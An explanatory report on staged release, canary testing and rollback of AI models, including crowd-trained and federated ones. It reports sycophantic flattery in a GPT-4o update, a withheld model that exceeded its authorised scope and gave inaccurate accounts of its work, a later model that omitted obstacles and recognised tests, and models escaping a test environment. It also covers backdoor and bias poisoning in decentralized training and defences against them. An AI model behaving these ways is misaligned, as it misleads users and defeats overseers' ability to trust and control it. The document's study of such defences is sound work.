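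For a service that answers separate requests, rollback can be as simple as sending traffic back to the old model. Some operators double their costs by running two copies of the system so that they can switch immediately. Rolling back a system that acts in the world takes more care. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes robots whose operator must restore the earlier version and then recheck that the robot's current state complies with its rules.

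A rollback may also need to restore the components around the model. If a release changed the search index or the way the system prepares its inputs, the previous weights may work badly with the new components. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends storing and restoring the whole configuration together.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of the release that includes the versions the operator compared, when the canary ran, how much traffic it received, the measurements and the reason for any rollback. Somebody must have explicit authority to stop the release.

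A crowd-trained model also needs a record of which contributions went into each version. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a model co-versioning registry. With 100 devices and 100 rounds, the registry tracks 10,000 local models and 100 combined ones. Storing all the local models takes about 100 gigabytes if each is 10 megabytes, or 100 terabytes if each is 10 gigabytes. Lo and colleagues took the pattern from four general tools for managing machine-learning versions, not from any of the 231 federated learning papers they had reviewed.

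#### Good updates and outdated ones

Rolling back a release removes every update in it, including the good ones. If a release combines seven daily updates that would each have added 0.2 points of accuracy, and one of them also contains a fault, the rollback removes a gain of 1.4 points. Rolling back a smaller release loses less, but each release needs its own canary and soak periods.

After a rollback, contributors may still be training from the withdrawn version. Suppose a parameter was 0.50 in the last accepted model and 0.53 in the withdrawn one. A contributor who started from 0.53 trains it to 0.55 and returns the whole model. If this contributor has a tenth of the weight in the next average, a tenth of the withdrawn change comes back. Sending only the difference, +0.02, avoids directly restoring that change, but the contributor still calculated the difference for a model that is no longer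 in use.

The usual remedy is to label each update with the model version it started from and reject updates that started from a withdrawn version. Lo and colleagues report that doc.ai, a company developing federated learning for medical research, keeps a register of clients to make sure updates apply to the current model.

If training continues during the canary, later rounds build on a candidate that might fail. At the pace of Google's keyboard model, 600 rounds a day, a two-day canary would add 1,200 such rounds, and the operator would have to discard or repeat them all if the candidate failed.

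#### Finding the harmful contribution

If the operator has kept the individual updates, it can search for the cause by combining parts of the batch again. Suppose one of 1,000 updates from a single round caused the fault:

1. The operator goes back to the accepted model from which the round started.
2. It averages the first 500 updates and applies them to that model, then does the same separately with the other 500.
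3. It tests both resulting models for the fault that caused the rollback.
4. It splits the half that shows the fault and repeats the procedure until one update remains.

This takes ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. The operator can then average the other 999 updates and recover their work. If the release contains many rounds, the operator first has to find the round where the fault appeared, by testing the stored versions in the same way. Removing an update from an early round doesn't remove its influence on the later rounds, so contributors have to repeat them.

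The search can also go wrong. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten steps are right only about 60 per cent of the time. If several updates are harmful, both halves may fail, and a fault that needs a combination of updates may disappear when the operator separates them. Each remaining update also has more weight as the groups shrink, so an honest contributor with unusual data may seem to be at fault, as with the image classifiers that were useless alone but helpful when averaged with others.

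A narrow bias is easier to trace than to discover. Once someone has reported the bias toward the glove supplier, the operator can write 100 questions about gloves and count how often the model recommends that supplier at each step.

If the operator uses secure aggregation, it has only the totals for groups of contributors, so it can trace a harmful update only to a group. Avent and colleagues describe phones as clients that the server cannot address individually and that will probably take part only once in a training task. Even if the operator identifies the harmful update, it may not know which phone to exclude.

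### Staged release in hospitals

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, a literature review by Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), recommends testing a new combined model at each hospital and then releasing it to a small pilot group. If performance drops, the data drift further from what the model learned, or a privacy control fails, the federation returns to the last approved version.

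For every training round, they would record the participating hospitals, the software version, the training and privacy settings, each hospital's test results and whether the model was approved. Accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a hospital changing how it prepares its data, so they would also track the version of each hospital's data format. They would pause any hospital that repeatedly fails its checks or sends abnormal updates.

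Like GovTech, Gorkhali and Shrestha warn that a stable overall score can hide a decline at one hospital or in one group of patients. Breaking the score down by hospital and group would again miss a bias that affects all of them equally.

A hospital canary is slow because it covers few patients. If the pilot hospital uses the model for 100 patients a day, collecting 13,800 cases takes 138 days, compared with 1.4 days for the assistant. The pilot hospital's patients also differ from those elsewhere, so a fair comparison would randomly assign patients within the hospital to the old or the new model. Shadow running may suit hospitals better, because doctors can compare both models' predictions with the confirmed diagnosis without having relied on the new model.

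These recommendations come from a literature review that includes no measurements from a working federation. Gorkhali and Shrestha call for trials in realistic deployments and cite an earlier survey that found researchers had paid little attention to the day-to-day operation of federated systems. How often and how quickly hospitals roll back federated models remains unknown.

### What rollback cannot undo

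A rollback changes which model answers later requests, but it does not undo what people have already done with earlier answers. A laboratory that ordered from a supplier the withdrawn model favoured has still spent the money, and a patient may already have had the wrong treatment. For AI agents that can send messages or make payments, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for transaction controls and planned compensation for irreversible actions. The operator also needs a log of which users received answers from the withdrawn version so that it can warn them.

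Recovering from a bad update can take much longer than reversing it. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not simply download the correction. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that it took until 24 July, five days after the withdrawal, for more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors to be back online. The figure reached about 99 per cent on 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

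An operator also cannot control copies on other people's machines. An offline phone keeps the withdrawn model until it reconnects. If the operator has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using them, train them further or pass them on under another name. The operator can publish a warning and a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

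## Releases that passed their checks and were reversed, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made seven changes to their AI assistants that passed the companies' checks but later had to be reversed or repaired. The companies' own staff made every change with good intentions, so none involved weight updates from outsiders or a planted bias. The cases are still relevant here because both companies already tested new versions offline and on a few users first, and both published unusually detailed accounts of how the faults got past those checks.

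### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

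User ratings are often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but a hypothetical example shows how changing them can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

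User ratings are a form of crowd contribution, so this case is the closest here to a crowd-trained model. Many people with a mild preference for answers that agree with them can push a model in the same direction without coordinating, so the problem did not require hostile raters.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI tested the combined model too, but not for sycophancy. An operator who screens each contributor's update separately could miss a combined effect, which is a reason to test the combined candidate as well.

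#### What the tests measured

Offline tests covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

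Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some felt its behaviour was slightly off, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. This was weak evidence because the update's training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so higher ratings in the trial would show that the training had worked but wouldn't rule out side effects.

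The company had to choose between good numbers and its testers' unease, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The flattery probably affected a large share of conversations, unlike the glove-supplier bias. The problem was the scoring, because the offline tests barely registered the change and users may have rated it as an improvement.

#### From release to reversal

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
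|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The update went from its first users to everyone in about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them only if OpenAI had measured something that revealed the fault. The earlier trial had given a favourable result.

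Changing the model's instructions was the quickest fix. OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

#### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, train the model explicitly against sycophancy and let people choose among several default personalities.

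OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May that focused on its release process. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat faults such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some releases, better offline tests and user trials, and release notes that list known limitations even for small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

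### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

A model can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in its Claude models to the software and servers that run them.

| Fault | Start | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September |
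| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Most likely word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle very long inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misrouted many more. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

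An error that affects a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one misrouted request. The chances were not independent, because follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests.

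The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third was in the last step of generating text, when the system picks the next word or word fragment from the most likely candidates. A shortcut for finding those candidates sometimes left out the most likely one. This depended on details such as how many requests the system processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

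A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the flaw in that shortcut. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. CrowdStrike's earlier updates had similarly worked only because a wildcard kept the sensor from reading a missing value. In both cases, trouble-free operation was poor evidence that the next change would be safe.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

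Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, has engineers try the system, and releases changes to a small canary group first. It says these steps did not work partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task containing one could still score full marks, and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Users complained from early August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the decline look random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made failures hard to examine.

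Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. That should help with faults like the misrouting, because testing the model on a correctly configured server doesn't show what happens to requests sent to the wrong one.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

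In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three separate causes, all in the product built around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays at medium effort. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the high default. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but staff misjudged how much users would mind it.

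The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour's break, making it cheaper and quicker to resume. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less of a record of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

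The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

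#### The instruction that passed weeks of tests

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers, and added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The limits were 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations Anthropic ran.

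While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

The company doesn't report how many items that evaluation contained. If it had 500 items and accuracy was about 80 per cent, an unpaired difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 3-point drop on one evaluation among several could easily be chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, but the two results aren't fully independent because both models answered the same questions. Acting on this evidence was still reasonable, because removing one sentence takes very little effort. An operator can demand less proof for a reversal than for a release when the reversal is easy and the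 older version is known to work.

Anthropic promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version customers get. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it will add soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

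| Change | What the checks missed | Who noticed | Time until reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No test scored sycophancy | Some testers had doubts beforehand; users and staff saw the problem after release | About 5 days |
| Anthropic's three faults of 2025 | Noisy evaluations, and a model that recovered from isolated errors | Mainly users | 8 days to about 6 weeks |
| Lower reasoning effort | Nothing, but staff misjudged the trade-off | Users | 34 days |
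| Deleted reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | 15 days |
| Word limits | A decline that only a broader set of evaluations showed | Staff, while investigating users' complaints | 4 days |

Staff decided on every reversal and repair. Neither company reports that an automatic trigger fired, and it is hard to see which ordinary trigger would have. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic model, so a rollback rule based on their ratings would probably have let the rollout continue. Anthropic could have set a rollback to trigger when complaints passed a limit, but it found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation, so a limit low enough to catch them might also have reversed many good releases.

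Six of the seven changes did not change the model's weights. A gate that tests only new weights would not have examined those six, so an operator also needs to test the prompt, the settings and the servers that deliver the answers. Overlapping changes made the causes harder to find in both of Anthropic's investigations. An operator that released a new crowd-trained model every day would have the same difficulty and would need to leave more time between releases to avoid it.

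These faults annoyed people, and some complaints were specific enough to help engineers find the cause. Most of the faults still took more than a week to repair, which is discouraging for anyone relying on complaints to expose a narrow bias.

We can't calculate a failure rate for gates from these cases, because companies publicly describe faults that customers noticed but rarely the updates that their tests stopped. Seven failures could be a large or a tiny share of the faulty changes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested that year.

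### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

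OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding off on releasing a new model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain said it also fell short in how it told users about its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

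The new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as more capable at complex work. Jain said there was a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A gate that measured only task completion would therefore probably have passed GPT-6.1 Astra, much as user ratings had favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

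This time, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that got worse. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it had already reported a new set of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as people intend. Among other things, they tested whether a model stays within its authorised scope, and GPT-6 Astra did better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not said whether it ran the same evaluations on GPT-6.1.

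The fault was also much broader than a preference for one glove supplier. A model can exceed its instructions or misreport its work in almost any long task, so a test made up of such tasks offers many chances to observe the fault.

The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour. But it also followed a summer in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training and other work with its most capable models after a different model got round a block on internet access. The company may have been stricter than it would have been a year earlier with the same test results. Its statement gave no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed rule or whether managers made a judgement.

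OpenAI did not withhold GPT-6.1 Terra, a related model. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers Terra and includes a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it had held back the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

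According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently does not require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot judge how much reporting had improved since that model.

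OpenAI also reported more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model recognised when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than with users will get misleadingly high scores, so a behaviour gate could pass the kind of model that OpenAI withheld in September.

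## Open training networks that score each contribution, 2025 to 2026

Anyone with suitable hardware can join an open training network and send updates without approval. The operator therefore usually doesn't know who made an update, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic knew who had made each of the changes they later reversed. For this reason, open networks check each contribution before it enters the model.

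The largest example is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), almost all from web pages. Participants didn't need approval, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which rules out most volunteers. The project coordinated them through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for their work. The rewards give people a reason to claim work they haven't done.

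In each round, participants train their copies of the model for 20 minutes on text the project has assigned to them. They upload a compressed update, which keeps only 64 of every 4,096 values, to storage that all participants can read. Unlike secure aggregation, this lets the operator test every update separately, but it also lets participants copy each other's updates.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

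Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program called the validator runs it in every round:

1. The validator makes fast checks on all participants, such as whether they are online and whether their copy matches the shared model.
2. It picks some of the participants for a closer test, because testing everyone would take too long. It applies each one's update to the current model and measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after.
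3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text.
4. It updates a ranking of participants that carries over from round to round.
5. It combines these results into a final score and selects the contributors for the round, up to a limit of 20.
6. The system scales the selected updates by their median size and averages them.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The improvement from an update is:

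gain = loss of the current model − loss of the model after a small step along the update

Gauntlet's original description, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), explains that the step is smaller than the one used in training because a single contribution is noisier than an average of many. It gives this formula for comparing assigned with random text:

new score = γ · old score + (1 − γ) · sign(gain on assigned text − gain on random text)

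The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. In this invented example, γ is 0.9 and all three participants start with a score of 0.50:

| Update | Gain on assigned text | Gain on random text | Sign | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 0.012 | 0.008 | +1 | 0.55 |
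| Copy of another participant's update | 0.007 | 0.008 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Random numbers | −0.002 | −0.003 | +1 | 0.55 |

Honest training helps most on the text a participant has trained on. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on any other, and the sign is about equally likely to be +1 or −1. After ten rounds of copying, the score would average about 0.17. The random numbers pass this comparison by luck, but they make the model worse on both batches, so the ranking should put the participant who submitted them near the bottom.

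The ranking uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. It can compare participants the validator tested in different rounds, and it prevents one lucky batch from deciding who contributes.

Scaling limits the influence of unusually large updates. If five updates have sizes 2, 3, 3, 4 and 30, scaling the last one down to the median size, 3, divides every change in it by ten. Like norm clipping, scaling requires no knowledge of what the update does.

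On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9. The limit was 20, so the checks probably rejected some updates even when places were free. Lidin and colleagues don't break the rejections down by cause or report a trial with deliberately hostile participants, so the share of bad updates that Gauntlet caught in this run is unknown.

#### What the loss reveals about a narrow bias

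Loss reflects favouritism, which is an advantage over the right-or-wrong scores in earlier examples. Suppose web pages mention four suppliers of laboratory gloves equally often, and the current model gives each name a probability of 25 per cent. Its average loss on those names is 1.4. If an update raises one supplier to 97 per cent and leaves the others with 1 per cent each, the average loss rises to about 3.5, because three times out of four the text names a supplier to which the model now gives a probability of only 1 per cent.

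But the dilution formula applies here too. If one token in a million is the name of a glove supplier, the rise of 2.1 adds only 0.0000021 to the average loss, almost 4,000 times less than the honest participant's gain of 0.008 on random text. A batch of 100,000 tokens would contain no supplier's name about 90 per cent of the time. Gauntlet would therefore give nearly the same score to a useful update with the glove bias as to one without it.

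Comparing assigned with random text doesn't help either. It tests whether participants did their own work, and even a perfect result wouldn't show what else they had trained on.

#### Checks on the whole model

Lidin and colleagues describe no hidden test suite for checkpoints (saved versions of the whole model) and no rule for when to roll back to an earlier one. They did monitor training, and when the loss and several other measures stopped improving late in the run, they reduced the step size of each combined update. They also published intermediate checkpoints, which would have made a rollback possible.

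The final evaluation of Covenant-72B used public benchmarks. On MMLU, a college-level test, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it scored 80.6, against 84.3. These results are good evidence that the model has no large capability regression, but they provide almost no evidence about how it answers questions about glove suppliers.

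The project also kept control of the training data. For roughly the last 90 of about 6,190 rounds, the team switched participants to higher-quality text, which made up little more than 1 per cent of all the tokens. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent, while the HellaSwag score fell by 0.8 points, the largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks. A gate that allowed a one-point loss on each benchmark would have accepted the result.

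After the open run, the team fine-tuned the model offline on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and other material to produce Covenant-72B-Chat. The project therefore controlled the last stage of the chat version's training. Fine-tuning may weaken a bias from the open stage, but the operator can't rely on this. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that backdoors in language models can survive both fine-tuning on example answers and training on human feedback.

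### Networks that split the model between contributors

Gauntlet can test each update separately because every participant trains a whole model. Some newer networks give each participant only part of a model, which lets people with ordinary computers join but makes their contributions harder to judge.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of this kind, also on Bittensor. A central program assigns each participant one layer of the model. Participants with the first layer read the text and pass on lists of numbers, called activations. Those with later layers transform the activations, and those with the last layer calculate the loss. Corrections then travel back through the layers. A single layer can't predict a word by itself, so each participant's work has no loss score of its own.

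IOTA's validators check calculations by picking a participant at random, repeating part of that participant's work and comparing the two sets of activations. Participants don't know when a validator is watching, so they can't behave well only during checks. Payment depends on how many batches they process correctly, and each payment score expires after a fixed time.

Repeating the work shows whether a participant calculated the right output from the input they received, but not whether that input was good. If a bias came from the training text, every later participant could process the biased input correctly and pass the check.

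Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, a method for estimating each participant's effect on the finished model. Batches take different routes through the network, so the operator can compare the loss on routes that include a participant with the loss on routes that don't. With three layers and ten participants per layer, there are 1,000 possible routes, and each participant is on 100 of them. They left CLASP out of the first release because it needed more research. Because it would use the average loss, it would hardly detect a change in the model's performance on one subject.

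Agora, from the company Pluralis Research, has completed a much larger public run with a divided model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each worker machine held one of the model's seven stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, yet the training loss stayed close to that of a reference model trained centrally. This is strong evidence that the system copes with unreliable machines, but much weaker evidence that it copes with dishonest ones.

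A program called the Authorizer controls entry. It verifies the software package each new machine runs, much as Google checks that an Android phone is genuine. This makes it harder to take part with altered software. The Authorizer also assigns the machine to a stage that needs help and limits how quickly new machines join. Pluralis monitors each machine, including the size of its corrections, and saves checkpoints of the run.

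Avraham and colleagues see a benefit in no single party ever holding all the weights, because the model's value then stays with the people who trained it. But this makes a hidden test harder to run. Someone has to either bring the seven stages together or send the test questions through the network in the same way as training text. Sending them through the network would pass the questions in some form through contributors' machines, and the operator could no longer be sure they were hidden.

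### CHORUS: neighbours screen each other's adapters

Some groups train a model together without a central operator. Each member sends its results to a few neighbours and averages what it receives with its own. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with 16 simulated organisations that had three neighbours each. They all started from the same language model, left its weights unchanged, and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights of about 80 megabytes.

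One hostile member trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger word. Without a defence, the backdoor spread to members who had never seen a poisoned example. By the end, the attacker's direct neighbours refused 48 to 63 per cent of requests with the trigger, depending on the model and data. In one setting, refusals stayed near the normal level for about the first 12 of 24 rounds and then rose steeply, so even tests that included the trigger would have found little if they had ended halfway through the rounds.

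Biswas and colleagues' defence, CHORUS, lets members judge an adapter by its behaviour. Everyone who receives the adapter runs two tests on it.

The first test uses language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompts. The receiver gives the adapter 30 prompts, each with three examples of a request and an answer. In one of the three examples, the request contains an odd word and the answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new request containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal much more often than a clean one does. A receiver flags the adapter if the adapter refuses more than 25 per cent of the prompts, and the group rejects it if more than half of the receivers flag it.

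The receiver doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. When Biswas and colleagues used "the" as the odd word in one comparison, the backdoored adapter still refused 60 per cent of the prompts, while a clean one refused 6.7 per cent. But the signal weakens as training continues. The attacker's average score fell from 93 per cent in round 3 to 47 per cent in round 24.

The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised:

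1. The receiver repeats the prompts with a helpful answer in place of the refusal and collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing.
2. The receivers share these phrases.
3. Each receiver measures how much more likely the adapter is to produce a phrase after seeing it in an example. This increase is the adapter's movability.
4. The receiver divides the result by the movability of its own adapter for the same phrase, and rejects the other adapter if the ratio is below 0.1.

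An adapter that has memorised a phrase is already likely to produce it, so another exposure makes little difference. In one case, an example raised the phrase's likelihood under the receiver's own adapter by 1.07 on a logarithmic scale, but changed it by −0.08 under the attacker's. The ratio of the attacker's change to the receiver's was −0.07, so the receiver rejected the attacker's adapter. Phrases that every assistant uses could cause false alarms, so the receiver first discards those whose likelihood barely changes under its own adapter.

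#### Results and assumptions

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two sets of instructions:

| | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered requests that the attacker's neighbours refused | 48–63% | 0.2–23% | 0–2.2% |
| Hostile adapters caught | none | 75–97% | 100% |
| Honest adapters rejected | none | 34–37% | 0.1–4.7% |

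AlignIns, an existing method that compares the adapters' weights, rejected over a third of honest contributions. It was designed for a central server that sees every update, so a group of three neighbours was a difficult setting for it. The remaining 2.2 per cent under CHORUS is close to the rate at which clean models refuse such requests.

Biswas and colleagues tried the two tests separately in one setting, and each caught about nine in ten hostile adapters. The first test works from the start but weakens later, while the second needs a few rounds to collect phrases. An attacker who trained an adapter to evade the first test succeeded later in the run, but the second test still caught the adapter.

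The perfect catch rate covers 864 decisions from only 12 runs, with one attacker each. If we treat the runs as 12 independent trials, the result is compatible with CHORUS failing against up to about 22 per cent of such attackers. The second test's limit of 0.1 also lies in a gap that the researchers found in their own runs, between the highest ratio for a hostile adapter (0.024) and the lowest for an honest one (0.110). An honest adapter with slightly less typical data could fall below the limit.

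CHORUS needs no shared validation data, because each member writes its prompts from 160 private examples. BaFFLe's clients also vote using private data, but they need labelled examples and judge the combined model. CHORUS assumes that most of each member's neighbours are honest. It also assumes that the member's own adapter is clean enough to serve as a reference, because a member that had already absorbed the backdoor would judge it poorly. Screening makes each run take three to four times as long.

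CHORUS's most important limitation for detecting narrow bias is that it looks for refusals. The defender no longer has to guess the trigger, but still has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. An adapter that favours one glove supplier answers every request, so it would pass the first test. It would probably pass the second too, because it would not repeat the supplier's name in response to prompts on other subjects.

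### Checking the gatekeeper

In all these systems, contributors and users have to trust whoever runs the checks. An operator could claim that a candidate passed a hidden test that was never run, or test one version and release another. Publishing the test would let others repeat it but make it useless for later candidates. Publishing the weights isn't always acceptable either.

#### Proving a score without showing the model

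*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic solution. An outside auditor first chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The operator then publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a set of values that reveals nothing about the weights but makes it practically impossible to change them afterwards. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the commitment is published. The operator runs the model on these texts and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify that the committed weights produced the score without seeing the weights.

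This order keeps the texts hidden until the operator can no longer change the model. The operator then sees them, so the auditor needs new texts for the next candidate.

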